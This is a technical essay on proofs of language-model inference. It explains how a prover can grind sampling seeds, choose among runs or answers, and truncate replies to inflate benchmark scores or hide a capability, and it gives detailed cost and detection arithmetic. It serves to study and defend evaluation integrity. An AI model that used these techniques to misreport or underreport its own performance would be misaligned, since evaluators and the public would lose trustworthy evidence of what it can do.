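# Verifiable randomness and seed grinding in proofs of sampled language model outputs

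## What does a proof of a sampled output claim, and what can it leave open?

A large language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a short program then draws one at random. Two runs of the same model on the same prompt can therefore give different answers, one correct and one wrong. This matters when a developer reports how often its model solves a set of problems or refuses a set of dangerous requests, because outsiders usually cannot check that the reported answers are the ones the model happened to give.

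A proof of inference addresses part of this difficulty by letting a developer show that a particular model produced a given output from a given prompt. The developer fixes the model beforehand by publishing a short value. The prover runs the model and constructs the proof, and in an evaluation is usually the developer or the company that hosts the model. The verifier checks the proof and need not trust the prover. Such proofs now exist for large models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that generates them and that Anthropic and its collaborators tried on a model with 400 billion parameters.

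A proof that a model generated an output may not show that the prover ran the model only once. The prover may run it many times with different random numbers, discard the answers it dislikes, and prove only the one it keeps. This is called seed grinding. The verifier can't detect it by checking the computation, because every step of the kept run is correct. Whether a proof excludes seed grinding depends on the exact statement proved, particularly on where that statement puts the random numbers.

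### From scores to a token

At each position, the model outputs a list of scores called logits, one for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. A token i with logit zᵢ gets probability exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all entries j, where T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. Many systems then apply nucleus sampling, or top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least p. It drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

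*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Ollama and Hugging Face software then draws a token. The program adds up the probabilities along the vocabulary, takes a random number u between 0 and 1, and outputs the first token at which the running total exceeds u.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, A to D, and the exponentials of their logits at temperature 1 are 10, 6, 3 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 20, gives the probabilities in the table. Halving the temperature doubles every zᵢ/T, which squares every exponential, giving 100, 36, 9 and 1.

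| Token | Probability | Running total | Running total with top-p 0.9 | Running total at half the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.526 | 0.685 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.993 |
| D | 0.05 | 1 | dropped | 1 |

If u is 0.62, the running total of the probabilities first passes it at B, so the program outputs B. With top-p at 0.9, A and B together reach only 0.8, so the program keeps C and drops D. After rescaling, the total still first passes 0.62 at B, and the output is still B. At half the temperature, A alone has probability 0.685, so the same u gives A.

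The table also shows which values of u produce a given token. At temperature 1 and without top-p, any u below 0.5 gives A, any u from 0.5 up to 0.8 gives B, and so on. Someone who can choose u can therefore get any of the four tokens. If they can only redraw u at random, they need twenty tries on average to get D, the least likely token.

To sample tokens, a program uses a pseudorandom generator to expand one short random string, the seed, into as many numbers as the text requires, so it does not need new physical randomness for each token. Without the seed, nobody can feasibly tell these numbers from truly random ones. In Rinberg and colleagues' sampler, the number for position i is a hash of the seed and i, so a verifier with the seed can recompute the number at any position without going through the earlier ones.

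The weights W, the prompt x and the seed r determine the whole text y, so one can write y = F(W, x, r), where F includes the temperature, the top-p value, the order of the vocabulary and the method of drawing tokens. The serving program vLLM, for example, uses the Gumbel-max trick, which adds seed-derived noise to the logarithm of every token's probability and outputs the token with the highest sum. This yields each token exactly as often as the running-total method does, but the two methods will often pick different tokens from the same seed. A seed therefore determines the text only under a sampling rule specified in this much detail. F must also always give the same output for the same inputs. Ordinary floating-point inference does not guarantee this, because the order in which a chip adds numbers can vary, which changes the rounding and occasionally the token.

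### Commitments and proofs

A cryptographic hash function maps data of any length to a short digest, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. A small change to the input gives a digest that looks unrelated to the old one. To commit to data, the committer hashes it together with a random string (a salt) and publishes the digest, which reveals nothing useful about the data but prevents the committer from swapping in other data later. For large data such as a set of weights, the usual construction is a Merkle tree, which hashes the data in pieces and then repeatedly hashes pairs of digests until a single root remains. The owner can later reveal one piece, which others can check against the root, and keep the rest hidden.

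A proof has a public part, the statement, and usually a private part, the witness, which only the prover holds. The system is sound if no feasible prover can make the verifier accept a false statement, except with some very small probability. It is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Developers of closed models need zero-knowledge. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system without it and calculates that a client could recover every weight of the model from about 19,000 proofs, so the system as built suits only models whose weights are already public.

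In the zero-knowledge case, *NanoZK* (2026), a proof system for language models, specifies that the verifier learns only that some weights W consistent with the published commitment take the input x to the output y. Because a commitment binds its owner to one set of weights, W must be the committed weights. But this statement doesn't include a seed. If the model samples, the proof must also account for a seed, and the obvious place to put it is in the witness, next to the weights. The proof then shows only that some seed leads the committed weights from x to y, and no commitment fixes which seed that is.

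### Some seed, or a given seed

Two statements are then in play:

- *Some seed:* there is an r such that y = F(W, x, r).
- *Given seed:* y = F(W, x, r) for this particular r, and the prover did not choose r.

The some-seed statement is weaker than it looks. Suppose for now that r is the full list of random numbers, one per token. At each position in a text, every possible token has its own interval of u, as in the example above, so anyone can find an r for a given text by picking a number from the right interval each time. The some-seed statement therefore holds for every text unless one of its tokens has probability zero under the sampling rule. Top-p gives some tokens probability zero, and rounding can do the same to others. In Solberg's integer version of sampling, a token can never be sampled if it is less than about 2⁻¹³ times as probable as the most probable token.

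With a short seed, the some-seed statement excludes some answers, because the number of seeds is limited. Suppose that r has 256 bits and an answer has 100 tokens, each of which had probability one half at its position. The whole answer has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so about 2¹⁵⁶ of the 2²⁵⁶ seeds produce it. An answer of 1,000 such tokens has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and if somebody wrote it down in advance, almost certainly no seed produces it. A prover therefore cannot dictate a long text and pass it off as a sample.

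However, proving that some seed produces the text does not exclude selection. A prover that grinds runs the model on many seeds and keeps the draft it prefers. Every draft came from a seed, so the some-seed statement is true of all of them, including those the prover discards. A sound proof system rules out only false statements, so it does not prevent the prover from choosing among these drafts.

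A similar problem arises in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's proposal for proving the answers of commercial model services. Its proofs refer to the hash root of a recorded computation. Almost every possible root has some input that hashes to it, so proving that such an input exists proves almost nothing, and Song calls ordinary soundness "vacuous" there. Song therefore requires knowledge soundness, which means that a successful prover must actually hold the witness. Applied to the some-seed statement, this requirement helps with the dictated text of 100 tokens, because seeds that produce the text exist in enormous numbers but finding one would take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. It does nothing against selection, because a prover that has drawn fifty drafts holds the seeds for all fifty.

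The time needed for proving doesn't discourage seed grinding either, because only the chosen draft needs a proof. In Solberg's measurements, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, so ten extra drafts add roughly a fifth to a quarter to the total time for one proven answer. What a prover gains depends on what it wants. It can't realistically obtain an exact text this way, but if the model answers a question correctly one time in five, getting a correct answer takes five drafts on average.

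Some checks establish less than the some-seed statement. Rinberg and colleagues discuss fingerprinting methods, in which a verifier reruns the model over a finished text and compares its internal activations with those the provider reported. A match shows that the text is consistent with a pass through the model, but a provider could still write any text, compute the matching fingerprint afterwards and pass. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, says that FlashProve does not check sampling and that by default each of its proofs covers only the single most probable next token after a stretch of text.

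Getting from the some-seed statement to the given-seed statement requires moving r from the witness to the public statement, or doing something equivalent, but this is not enough. A prover that has tried fifty seeds can publish the fiftieth, and a reader cannot tell from the bits that it was not the first and only draw. The given-seed statement also includes the claim that the prover did not choose r. Checking y = F(W, x, r) provides no evidence for that claim, so the evidence has to come from how r was generated.

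Solberg builds this into the definition of the statement, which consists of the weight commitment, the decoding policy (temperature, maximum length and stop tokens), the prompt, the generated tokens, and a nonce. The nonce is a single-use 256-bit value that the client sends with the request. The seed is the SHA-256 hash of a fixed label, the nonce, the weight commitment, a hash of the prompt and the policy. The verifier recomputes the seed, and the proof shows that this seed yields the generated tokens, up to where the stopping rule ends the text. The server can't vary any of its inputs to the seed for this request, but Solberg acknowledges that it can still decline to answer when the seed is unfavorable.

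Song's design makes a different choice. The client sends a nonce there too, mainly so that the provider cannot replay an old response. The provider then draws a nonce of its own, 256 bits for each attempt, and this server nonce also enters the sampling noise. The provider can therefore draw one server nonce, look at the answer, and draw another. Song lists exactly this, a provider grinding its own server nonce, among the attacks that the system does not address. The reason lies in the threat that Song has in mind, which is a company that saves money by quietly serving a smaller model, coarser arithmetic or a shorter context. Grinding costs such a company extra computation and saves it none. For a developer who wants a high score the incentive runs the other way, and so a proof that is perfectly adequate for a paying customer may be of little use to the reader of an evaluation. (The default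 thresholds are lenient in another respect as well: a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every response and still pass.)

### What a seed needs

If the strength of the proof depends on where the seed r came from, the seed has to meet some requirements, and three seem to be enough. No one on the prover's side should be able to predict the seed before the model, the questions and the settings are final. The prover should not be able to bias it, and the verifier should be able to check that it is the right one. These requirements are independent, since a seed can meet any two and fail the third.

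If every evaluation must use the seed 42, the prover cannot bias the seed and anyone can check it, but the prover knows it in advance. It can run several checkpoints, or several wordings of the instructions, under seed 42 and commit to whichever does best. In the worked example, changing the temperature changed a single token from B to A while u stayed at 0.62. When the seed is known, the prover can vary any setting that is still open to search for a better output, just as it could by trying different seeds. Hashing the settings into the seed, as Solberg does, doesn't prevent this if the prover learns the nonce before committing to them. The prover could then get an entirely new seed by raising the maximum length from 4,096 tokens to 4,097, or by making any change to the prompt or the weights. To prevent this search, the prover must make its commitments before the nonce is known.

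The provider can bias Song's server nonce by redrawing it, even though the provider cannot predict what its random generator will return and the client can read the nonce in the first piece of the response. Adding a client's nonce to the same hash does not fix this, because whoever supplies the last input, knowing all the others, can try one value after another.

The same last-mover problem also appears in *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking inference across a network of computers. Each machine commits to its intermediate results, and once all commitments are public, they are hashed together into a joint seed that selects which positions the other machines will audit. The scheme's security argument is that no participant can predict these positions when it commits. This is convincing for every machine except the last to commit, which already has all the other commitments. If it can vary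 its own, it can compute the resulting seed for each variant before it posts one.

Checkability is the easiest requirement to overlook, because it depends on who is checking. A client who has just drawn a 256-bit nonce in private knows that it is fresh, but a journalist who reads the proof a year later cannot tell whether the client drew it at random or received it from the developer. This may not matter in a dispute between a client and a server, but it matters for a published score, because most readers were not present when the nonce was generated.

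### Token randomness and proof challenges

Proof systems also use randomness internally, and papers on proofs of inference mostly use the word "grinding" for attempts to manipulate that randomness. In an interactive proof, the prover first commits to a record of the computation, and the verifier then sends random challenges, such as a choice of which parts of the record to examine. If the prover knew that choice beforehand, it could forge the rest. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the interaction by having the prover hash everything it has sent so far and use the digest as the verifier's challenge. A cheating prover can then change a salt to get a new challenge and repeat this, hoping for one that misses the forged parts.

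Designers know this attack well and can bound its chance of success. Solberg notes that if a single attempt succeeds with probability ε, a prover that makes Q hash queries succeeds with probability at most about Qε. The remedy is to make ε small, and in Solberg's system it is 2⁻¹⁰³. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ challenge queries over the life of a service, including those from abandoned and retried proofs, and at the default threshold draws 105 random checks in each of three pools. If half of the work in a pool is bad, all 105 checks miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the chance of success after 2⁶⁴ attempts is about 2⁻⁴¹.

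Adding checks makes it infeasible to grind the challenges, because the prover is trying to get a false statement accepted and each check raises the expected number of attempts. This arithmetic does not apply to the seed that samples tokens. A prover who grinds that seed ends up with a true statement and an honest proof of it, which would pass a thousand checks per pool as easily as 105, and may need only a handful of attempts. The only remedy is to change the statement, so that the prover has to show that the output came from a given seed rather than from some seed.

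Song also offers a mode with an external seed, which needs 153 checks instead of 315 because it allows for only 2³⁰ sampling queries and accepts a larger error, 2⁻²⁰. The external seed determines which parts of the computation the proof examines. It is easy to confuse with the server nonce used to generate the tokens, which the provider still draws.

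## How far can a prover move a score by choosing among samples?

A prover that controls the seed can exploit it in two ways. In whole-run selection, it repeats an entire evaluation K times and reports one run. In per-question selection, it draws K answers to each question and reports one of them. Every proof remains valid in both cases, but per-question selection can move a score much further and takes much less compute.

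### Choosing one run out of many

Suppose an evaluation has n questions and the model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ. The score of a run is the share of correct answers. A single answer counts as 1 or 0 and has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If each answer uses its own random numbers, the answers are independent and their variances add up, so the variance of the score from run to run is

σ² = [p₁(1 − p₁) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)] / n²

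In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls this variation prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which arises because an evaluation contains only a sample of the questions it could have contained. A new seed does not change the questions, so seed grinding can exploit only prediction noise.

For 200 questions, each with pᵢ = 0.5, σ² is 50/40,000 and the standard deviation σ is 3.5 percentage points. Scores across many runs are roughly normally distributed around 50%. On average, the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a prover that reports the best of 100 runs gains about 8.9 points. Reporting the best of 1,000 runs gains about 11.5 points.

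The second figure is not much larger than the first, because the gain grows very slowly with K. To see why, let Z₁ to Z_K be the amounts by which the K runs differ from the mean score, and let M be the largest of them. For any positive number t, exp(tM) is one of the K terms exp(tZₖ), so it can't exceed their sum. Each term has the average value exp(t²σ²/2) if the scores are normal, which means that exp(tM) averages at most K·exp(t²σ²/2). Because the exponential function is convex, exp(t·E[M]), where E[M] is the average of M, is no larger than the average of exp(tM). Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln K)/σ, and then

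E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln K)

Going from 100 runs to 10,000 doubles the logarithm, so it raises this limit by only 41%. Scores are not exactly normal, but by Hoeffding's lemma the same limit holds for any success rates if one replaces σ with its largest possible value, 1/(2√n).

| Runs K | Average gain of the best run, in standard deviations | Limit √(2 ln K) | Gain in points if σ = 3.5 | Gain in points if σ = 2.5 |
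|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 11.5 | 8.1 |

A prover with a target can also keep running until it gets there. Ten points are 2.83 standard deviations in the example, and the normal distribution puts a run that far above the mean about once in 430 tries. (An exact count, which includes runs that score exactly 60%, gives about once in 350.)

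All this assumes that the model is as unpredictable as possible on every question, with pᵢ equal to 0.5. The term pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is then 0.25, but it is only 0.0475 when pᵢ is 0.05 or 0.95. If the model solves half of the 200 questions 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, its mean score is still 50%, but σ falls to 1.5 points and the best of 100 runs gains only 3.9 points. If the model always solves some questions and never solves the rest, every run has the same score, so the prover gains nothing by choosing among them.

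Real evaluations lie between these cases. Wang found that language models' success rates across a benchmark's questions roughly follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the mean score. This distribution is U-shaped, with many questions near 0 or 1, and it gives half the variance that equal success rates would. In the example, σ is then 2.5 points (last column of the table), and a gain of ten points takes about 30,000 runs instead of 430.

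### How much benchmark scores vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which a coding agent must resolve a real issue from a software project. They tested twelve configurations, each a combination of model, temperature and the program that connects the model to its tools, and ran each one ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Depending on the configuration, the standard deviation of the score was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one configuration, the model Qwen3-32B solved 23.9% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, compared with the 1.3 points predicted from the halved variance. Its best run scored 26.4%, so a developer who reported only that run would have gained 2.5 points. Bjarnason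 and colleagues warn that a claimed improvement of two or three points may be just a lucky run. With their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs gains about 2.3 points on average, so a developer could produce an improvement of that size on purpose.

Mathematics benchmarks are often much smaller, and their scores vary more. AIME, an American competition for secondary-school students, has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared models under uniform conditions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 28.7% on the 2024 problems, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten seeds, compared with the 5.8 that the halved variance predicts. The best of ten such runs would gain about 7 points, and the best of 100 about 12. On MATH500, which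 has 500 problems, the same model had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, although three seeds are too few to measure it well.

Two other papers report similar figures. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) repeats each evaluation eight times and gives standard deviations below 5% on AIME, below 2% on GPQA (a set of difficult science questions), and below 0.5% on its other benchmarks. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) repeats its evaluation with 16 seeds and finds a standard deviation of 2.0 points on the 2024 AIME problems. Each of those evaluations averages eight answers per question, which divides the standard deviation by √8, so runs with a single answer per question would have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. A rule that requires R answers to every question and counts all of them therefore divides the gain from whole-run selection by √R.

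Reporting only the best run can also distort comparisons between models, because it favors models whose scores vary more. One model might average 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, while a better one averages 55% with a standard deviation of 1 point. If both developers report the best of 100 runs, the weaker model scores about 58.9% and the stronger one about 57.5%. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, provides a small example in which two models had the same best score of 0.80, but one of them did not reproduce it in its other runs.

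A prover that can also choose the settings is not bound by the √(2 ln K) limit, which applies only to luck around a fixed mean, because changing the settings moves the mean. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, accuracy changed by up to 15%, and varying top-p changed it by up to 8%. They recommend tuning both for each model, which is reasonable for a fair comparison. But if a developer tunes on the same questions it reports results for, part of the gain again comes from selection.

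This variation does not show that anyone has ground seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that many published gains shrank or vanished under uniform conditions. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but the reruns showed no statistically significant gain over the model they had started from. Hochlehnert and colleagues do not allege deliberate selection, and they document innocent causes, such as different prompt formats and hardware. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also attributes disagreements between published AIME scores to the variance of single runs.

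### Choosing an answer for each question

Whole-run selection is inefficient because each run mixes good luck on some questions with bad luck on others, and the prover has to take both. Per-question selection lets it keep only the good luck. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, at least one of K answers is correct with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.3 and K = 10, this is 97%. A model that fails 70% of the time on every question can therefore get a nearly perfect score.

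A prover that wants a less conspicuous gain needs very little work. In the example with 200 questions, each with a one-half chance of a correct answer, an honest run leaves about 100 wrong answers. If the prover generates 40 extra answers to redraw 40 of these once each, about 20 will be correct and the score will rise by ten points. Gaining the same ten points by choosing the best of many full runs would take about 430 runs, or 86,000 answers.

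A developer may also want a low score, for example to make a model appear unable to help with a dangerous task. The prover then keeps a failure whenever it finds one, so a question counts as solved only if all K answers succeed, which has probability p^K. Ten draws reduce a success rate of 50% to an apparent 0.1%, and 50 draws reduce a rate of 90% to 0.5%.

Unequal success rates limit both kinds of manipulation. Redrawing can't produce a correct answer to a question that the model never solves, or a failure on one that it always solves. Under Wang's Beta distribution, the probability that K draws all fail averages (1 − p)(2 − p)…(K − p)/K! over the questions. The formula can be checked against published results, because researchers often report pass@K, the share of questions that a model solves at least once in K attempts. They use it to measure what a model can do with retries, but it is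 also the score that a prover would get by keeping the best of K answers to each question.

| Model and benchmark | One answer per question | K | Best of K if all success rates are equal | Best of K under the Beta distribution | Best of K as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stepwise Think-Critique*, AIME 2024 | 27.7% | 8 | 92.5% | 56.0% | 56.5% |
| *Stepwise Think-Critique*, AMC 2023 | 62.3% | 8 | over 99.9% | 88.6% | 83.7% |
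| Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 5 | 87.9% | 59.1% | 52.9% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 5 | 99.4% | 85.6% | 76.2% |

Assuming that every question has the same success rate gives poor predictions in every row. Predictions from the Beta distribution are within a point on AIME but five to nine points too high in the other rows. One likely reason is that no model can answer some of the questions, and Wang suggests giving these a success rate of zero to improve the fit. The measured gains are still large, at 13 to 29 points. Across Bjarnason and colleagues' twelve configurations, the largest gain from five attempts was 24.9 points.

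In the other direction, DeepSWE-preview solved 15.5% of the tasks in all five attempts, and Devstral-2 solved 49.1%. Someone trying to hide Devstral-2's coding ability with five draws per task would still have to report more than three quarters of its true score. More draws would lower the figure, but never below the share of tasks that the model solves every time. Seed grinding is therefore better at hiding a capability that the model shows inconsistently than one it shows reliably.

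Both kinds of selection are cheap because discarded samples need no proof. At the GPU prices Solberg uses, proving a 4,096-token request with a 32-billion-parameter model costs 6.4 cents, while generating an answer of that size without a proof costs about 0.13 to 0.16 cents. Proving one run of 200 such answers costs $12.80. Choosing the best of 100 runs adds $25 to $31 for the 99 discarded runs, and gaining ten points by per-question selection adds five or six cents for the 40 redrawn answers.

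### Looking for traces in the outputs

A verifier might hope to recognize selected outputs by their statistics, for instance because the score is suspiciously high or the answers are oddly uniform. For whole-run selection there is a strict limit on how well this can work. Let P be the probability that the record of a single honest run has some property. If the prover makes K runs and reports one, the reported record can have the property only if at least one of the K records has it. The probability of that is at most the sum of the K separate probabilities, so

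probability after selection ≤ K × P

The property can be anything one can determine from the record, including the length of the answers, the probability of each token or the bits of the seeds. The inequality doesn't depend on how the prover chooses or how much computing power the verifier has.

If a test gives a false alarm for 1% of honest runs, it has at most a 10% chance of catching a prover that reports the best of ten runs. To catch such a prover half the time, a verifier must accept a false-alarm rate of at least 5%. If the prover reports the highest-scoring of ten independent runs, a simple test that flags scores in the top 1% of honest runs catches it 9.6% of the time, so a more sophisticated test could do little better. To set that threshold, the verifier must know how honest scores are distributed, which it cannot learn from the reported run alone.

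A prover can escape this limit by selecting separately for each question. If it chooses among K answers to each of n questions, it is in effect choosing among Kⁿ complete records, so the factor in the inequality is Kⁿ instead of K. With ten draws for each of 200 questions, the factor is 10²⁰⁰, and the inequality no longer rules anything out. The factor for a single answer is still K, so one answer provides little evidence, but the combined evidence from 200 answers can become overwhelming.

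The verifier still needs a comparison, because a record with 97% correct answers from a model that succeeds 30% of the time may look just like the record of an excellent model. An auditor can provide one by rerunning the model with seeds that the prover did not choose. Suppose the auditor reruns only 20 of the questions. About 19 answers should be right if the reported 97% is accurate, and about six if the true rate is 30%. An auditor that rejects the report when fewer than 15 are right will be wrong less than once in 10,000 times in either case.

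A fresh run is much less conclusive against whole-run selection. In the example with σ = 3.5, the best of 100 runs scores about 58.9% and the auditor's run about 50%, but the difference between two honest runs has a standard deviation of 5 points, so a gap of 8.9 points could be chance. More fresh runs would give a precise estimate of the true mean and show that the reported score is 2.5 standard deviations above it. About 0.6% of honest runs score that high, which makes the result suspicious, though perhaps not enough for an accusation. Selection doesn't affect the auditor's own average, so a reader who only wants to know how good the model is can use that average without settling whether the developer cheated.

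To judge such gaps, the auditor also needs a good estimate of σ. Wang shows that computing the variance of the answers to each question and then averaging over the questions gives a far better estimate than the obvious method of comparing the total scores of a few runs. In Wang's example, with 100 questions and five answers to each, the obvious method's estimate has about 500 times the variance.

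### Correcting for a known number of tries

If the verifier knows an upper limit on K, they can also use the inequality to correct the reported statistics. Suppose a developer reports a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least this good if the model were no better than some standard. Under that assumption, a single honest run has a p-value of x or less with probability at most x, while a run selected from K has one with probability at most Kx. The verifier can therefore correct for selection by multiplying the reported p-value by the upper limit on K. For example, if the developer may have made up to 100 runs, a p-value of 0.001, which would ordinarily be strong evidence, becomes 0.1.

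Error margins need the same correction. In the example with σ = 3.5, a reader who trusts that there was only one run can be 95% confident that the model's mean score on these questions is no more than 5.8 points below the reported one. If there may have been 100 runs, the margin grows to 11.6 points.

A limit on the draws per question is less informative. If the prover keeps the best of K answers to each question and the resulting expected score is s, the true mean score is at least 1 − (1 − s)^(1/K) and at most s. With K = 10, a score of 97% is compatible with a true mean anywhere from about 30% to 97%, before allowing for chance variation. The true mean is at the lower end when all questions are equally hard for the model, and at the upper end when the model always solves 97% of the questions and never solves the rest.

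These corrections require the verifier to trust a limit on the number of runs. The proofs do not provide such a limit, because they do not cover unreported or aborted runs.

### Selection on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that doesn't use proofs. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million of these comparisons and found that the organizers had let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten active in the first three months of 2025. The paper discloses that several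 of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

To measure what such testing can gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the organizers that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The error margins were about plus or minus 20 points, so chance could easily produce a 17-point difference, but a company that could withdraw the lower score would have moved up four places. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing different versions, but the paper reports inconsistent results, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

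Companies usually test versions that really differ, so part of the gain is real. Singh and colleagues submitted two candidate versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. Some of that difference may reflect real quality, and choosing the better version is ordinary development work. The formula for σ doesn't cover such choices. Wang points out that its variances add up only if the randomness acts on each question independently, and a change in training can affect many answers at once.

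Singh and colleagues describe one problem that a commitment to the weights would solve: the version on the leaderboard may not be the one the company offers to the public. The commitment would not address the discarded versions. For those, the paper recommends that the leaderboard permanently publish every score and limit each company to a small number of private versions at a time, such as three. Publication matters more for the correction above, because readers could then count the tries. A company limited to three versions at a time could still test dozens in a year.

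## Would greedy decoding remove the problem?

A prover gains from selection only because its drafts differ. Greedy decoding removes the differences by always outputting the highest-scoring token. It is the limit of sampling as the temperature falls to zero, and most software offers it as "temperature 0". In the worked example with four tokens, halving the temperature raised the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.685. Halving it again gives 0.879, and as the temperature approaches zero, the interval of random numbers that produce A grows to cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The random number then has no effect on the output, so the prover gains nothing by trying different seeds.

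Under greedy decoding, the text becomes y = F(W, x), which doesn't depend on r. A prover that repeats an evaluation K times gets K identical records, so it gains nothing by selecting the best whole run or the best answer to each question. This requires F to be exact, because floating-point rounding can change the top token from one run to the next. F also needs a rule for breaking ties, such as choosing the tied token that comes first in the vocabulary. If a proof showed only that no token scores higher than the chosen one, the prover could pick any of the tokens that share the top score.

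Greedy decoding is also easy to prove. For a chosen token t, the prover shows that zₜ − zⱼ is at least zero for every other token j, which takes about 150,000 comparisons for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The proof needs no exponentials, running totals or random numbers.

### Proofs that stop at the top token

*DeepProve*, a proof system that works with the language models GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2, proves the computation from the input tokens to the highest-scoring next token, the argmax. FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, also checks a greedy token by default, on a much larger model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) states that the purpose is to let users check that a response came from the model a developer claims, not one that a routing service substituted to save money.

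The committed model is an integer-arithmetic version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, based on a third party's 4-bit release of the weights. According to Help Net Security, committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and each client downloads a 6.5 MB commitment. Solberg says this commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. At 24 requests per batch, that is 16.5 million requests, which agrees with Help Net Security's figure of roughly 16 million. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that a client must get the commitment from somebody it trusts. Otherwise a provider could commit to a cheaper model and truthfully prove that this model answered.

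Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists several limits of FlashProve from the technical report. The proof covers the model run in integer arithmetic with deterministic decoding, so a reply generated with floating-point arithmetic or random sampling may differ from the one proved. FlashProve also handles only mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights for each token, and contexts of at most 1,024 tokens. It hides the weights but not the architecture.

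On one H100 GPU, FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second, or one full window of 1,024 tokens every 9.3 seconds. This is roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time that vLLM needs for the same text. Each proof is 18.78 MB, and a verifier with 24 processor threads needs 17 seconds to check it. For an evaluation of 200 questions with one full window each, the prover would need about 31 minutes of GPU time, the verifier would need 57 minutes, and the proofs would total 3.8 GB.

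These figures are for the default policy, under which each proof checks one token, the greedy successor of the window. The proof takes all the text before that token as given, so it matters who wrote that text. If the window holds only the evaluator's question, the proof covers the first token of the reply, which is enough for a multiple-choice question that the model answers with a single letter. If the model reasons before it answers, the window must also contain the reasoning. A prover can then sample the reasoning many times, keep a draft that leads to the right letter, and prove that this letter is the greedy continuation. The prover needs as many drafts for this as it would without greedy decoding.

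To prevent this, the verifier could demand a proof for every token. With the same GPU time and proof size per window, a 500-token reply would require 78 minutes of GPU time and 9.4 GB of proofs. FlashProve's optional policy uses far fewer resources because it checks every token of a stored reply in one proof. Ticong reports that checking every token made no measurable difference to speed. This is plausible because a transformer computes the scores at all positions of a finished text in a single pass, and the prover has to prove most of that pass anyway.

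Even if the proof checks every token, the prover can still choose where the reply ends. Solberg notes that under FlashProve, a truncated reply still verifies as a shorter reply. Suppose a model writes that the answer is 12, then notices a mistake and changes it to 15. If 12 happens to be correct, the prover can cut the text before the correction. A greedy reply of 500 tokens can be cut at any of 500 points, so the proof must also cover the stopping rule, as Solberg's own system does.

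### Why ordinary replies fail an exact check

A strict policy would require the integer model's top token at every position. Ticong reports in eWeek that none of 192 stored replies from conventional floating-point inference met this standard. The researchers scored the replies without constructing full proofs, and the result does not mean that anyone had substituted another model.

The result fits with FlashProve's own separate comparison of the integer model with the 16-bit model, which Solberg cites. On two sets of Wikipedia text, the models' top tokens differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If mismatches were independent and occurred at 6.8% of positions, a 100-token reply would match throughout with probability 0.932¹⁰⁰, or about 0.09%, so we would expect none of 192 replies to match. A model usually predicts its own replies better than it predicts Wikipedia text, so the mismatch rate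 on replies may be lower. But even at 1%, a 500-token reply would match throughout only 0.7% of the time, or about one reply in 192. If some of the stored replies came from sampling, matches would be even rarer.

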